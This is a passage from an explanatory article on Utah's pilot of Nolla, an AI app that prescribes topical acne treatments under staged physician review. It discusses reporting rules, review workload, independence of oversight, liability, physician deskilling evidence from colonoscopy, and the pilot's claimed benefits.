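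| Reviewing physician | A treatment that doesn't fit the photographs or answers | Reject it in stage 1, or correct it afterwards |
| Nolla | Patterns in complaints and disagreements | Change or stop the software |
| Insurer | A rise in malpractice claims | Raise the price or refuse cover |
| State office | Problems in company reports and outside audits | Change the terms or end the pilot |

Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours. This pauses autonomous prescribing and restores full physician review, much as the factory robots slow down when their cameras lose sight of a walkway. But the rule works only if somebody recognises and reports the event. A patient whose skin burns may throw away the cream and cancel the subscription, and Nolla's records might then show only the cancellation.

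Returning to full review also takes staff. Suppose the AI issues 400 prescriptions a day and a physician needs three minutes to check each one. Reviewing a 10 per cent sample takes two hours a day, while full review takes 20 hours, or 40 if two physicians have to approve each prescription. A company with only enough physicians for the sample would have to turn patients away or rush the reviews. Waymo had a similar problem when hundreds of cars needed its remote agents at once and the agents could not keep up. This problem cannot show up in the first stage, which has only 100 patients.

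Staged review can catch an unsuitable drug, a missed hard stop or a misread photograph. It is much less likely to catch a pregnancy that begins two months after a patient starts tretinoin, or a 16-year-old using an older sister's account. It could also miss harm that builds up across many individually reasonable prescriptions. Widespread use of clindamycin, for example, can make resistant bacteria more common, and these may spread to people who have never used the app.

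The outside checks also have gaps. Nolla may insure itself, which would leave no separate insurer with a reason to examine its claims. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Fadul knows the system well, but someone with no stake in its success would be better placed to decide whether it should advance. The state plans to have independent auditors and academic health organisations examine the decision records. Their review could provide that independent judgement if they also see the photographs.

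A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription, including those no physician sees before the patient gets them. This gives patients someone to hold responsible, but in the later stages the physician is responsible for decisions they had no chance to stop.

A draft law that the office published in November 2026 would make this distinction explicit. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific person before that person receives it. Only Nolla's first stage would clearly meet that definition.

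Utah also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. The state office says its pilots do not interfere with the federal regulator's authority.

### Whether doctors keep their skills

Nolla's safeguards depend on doctors who can take over difficult cases and, after a serious incident, all cases. If AI handles most routine acne cases for years, some doctors may get less practice treating acne.

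The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

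The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer:

| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. One explanation is that doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

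However, the study was observational, and other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Detection with AI was also lower than detection without it had been before AI was introduced, which would be odd if lost skill were the only cause. The study couldn't show whether the decline would last or whether practice would reverse it.

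The Polish figures are a good reason to measure what happens in Utah, but they do not predict it, because choosing an acne cream is a different task from spotting a growth on a moving image. Nolla could regularly give its physicians some cases without the AI's recommendation and see whether their decisions get worse. This would also keep them in practice.

### The case for the pilot

The strongest argument for the pilot's safety is the short list of drugs the AI can prescribe. The list excludes pills, controlled substances and isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. For many mistakes, the worst likely result is irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment. Engineers can also test the hard stops thousands of times before any patient uses the app. These limits reduce the possible harm even if reviewers are tired or patients don't report problems, so the case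 for safety does not depend only on the first 100 patients.

The main potential benefit is better access to care. Nolla aims to make clinicians easier to reach, and according to ASCO AI in Oncology, about one in three Americans lives in a "health-care desert". Zach Boyd, director of the state office, cites high prices, long waits and a shortage of workers. In Fortune (2026), Margaret Busse of the Utah Department of Commerce made a similar case for the renewal pilot. A $4.99 app could help someone who would otherwise wait months for a dermatologist or go untreated. Fadul argues that the app would also give dermatologists more time for melanoma.

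Critics are right that the state has yet to demonstrate these benefits. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) called the renewal pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook" and urged wariness. Boyd told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The state cannot tell from those figures alone whether the patients did better than they would have with ordinary care. To find out, it could compare them with similar patients on a waiting list or at a clinic. It would also learn how often doctors make serious errors in such cases. If doctors erred this seriously with one in 100 patients, an AI with a rate below 0.6 per cent would be an improvement.

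Nolla has little reason to treat only acne. Fadul would like to lower the minimum age to 13 and sees promise in using AI to treat influenza and urinary tract infections. Doctronic's founders hope to add antibiotics. Good results with acne creams would be weak evidence that any of these changes is safe, since an untreated urinary infection can spread to the kidneys within days, before a weekly review catches the mistake.
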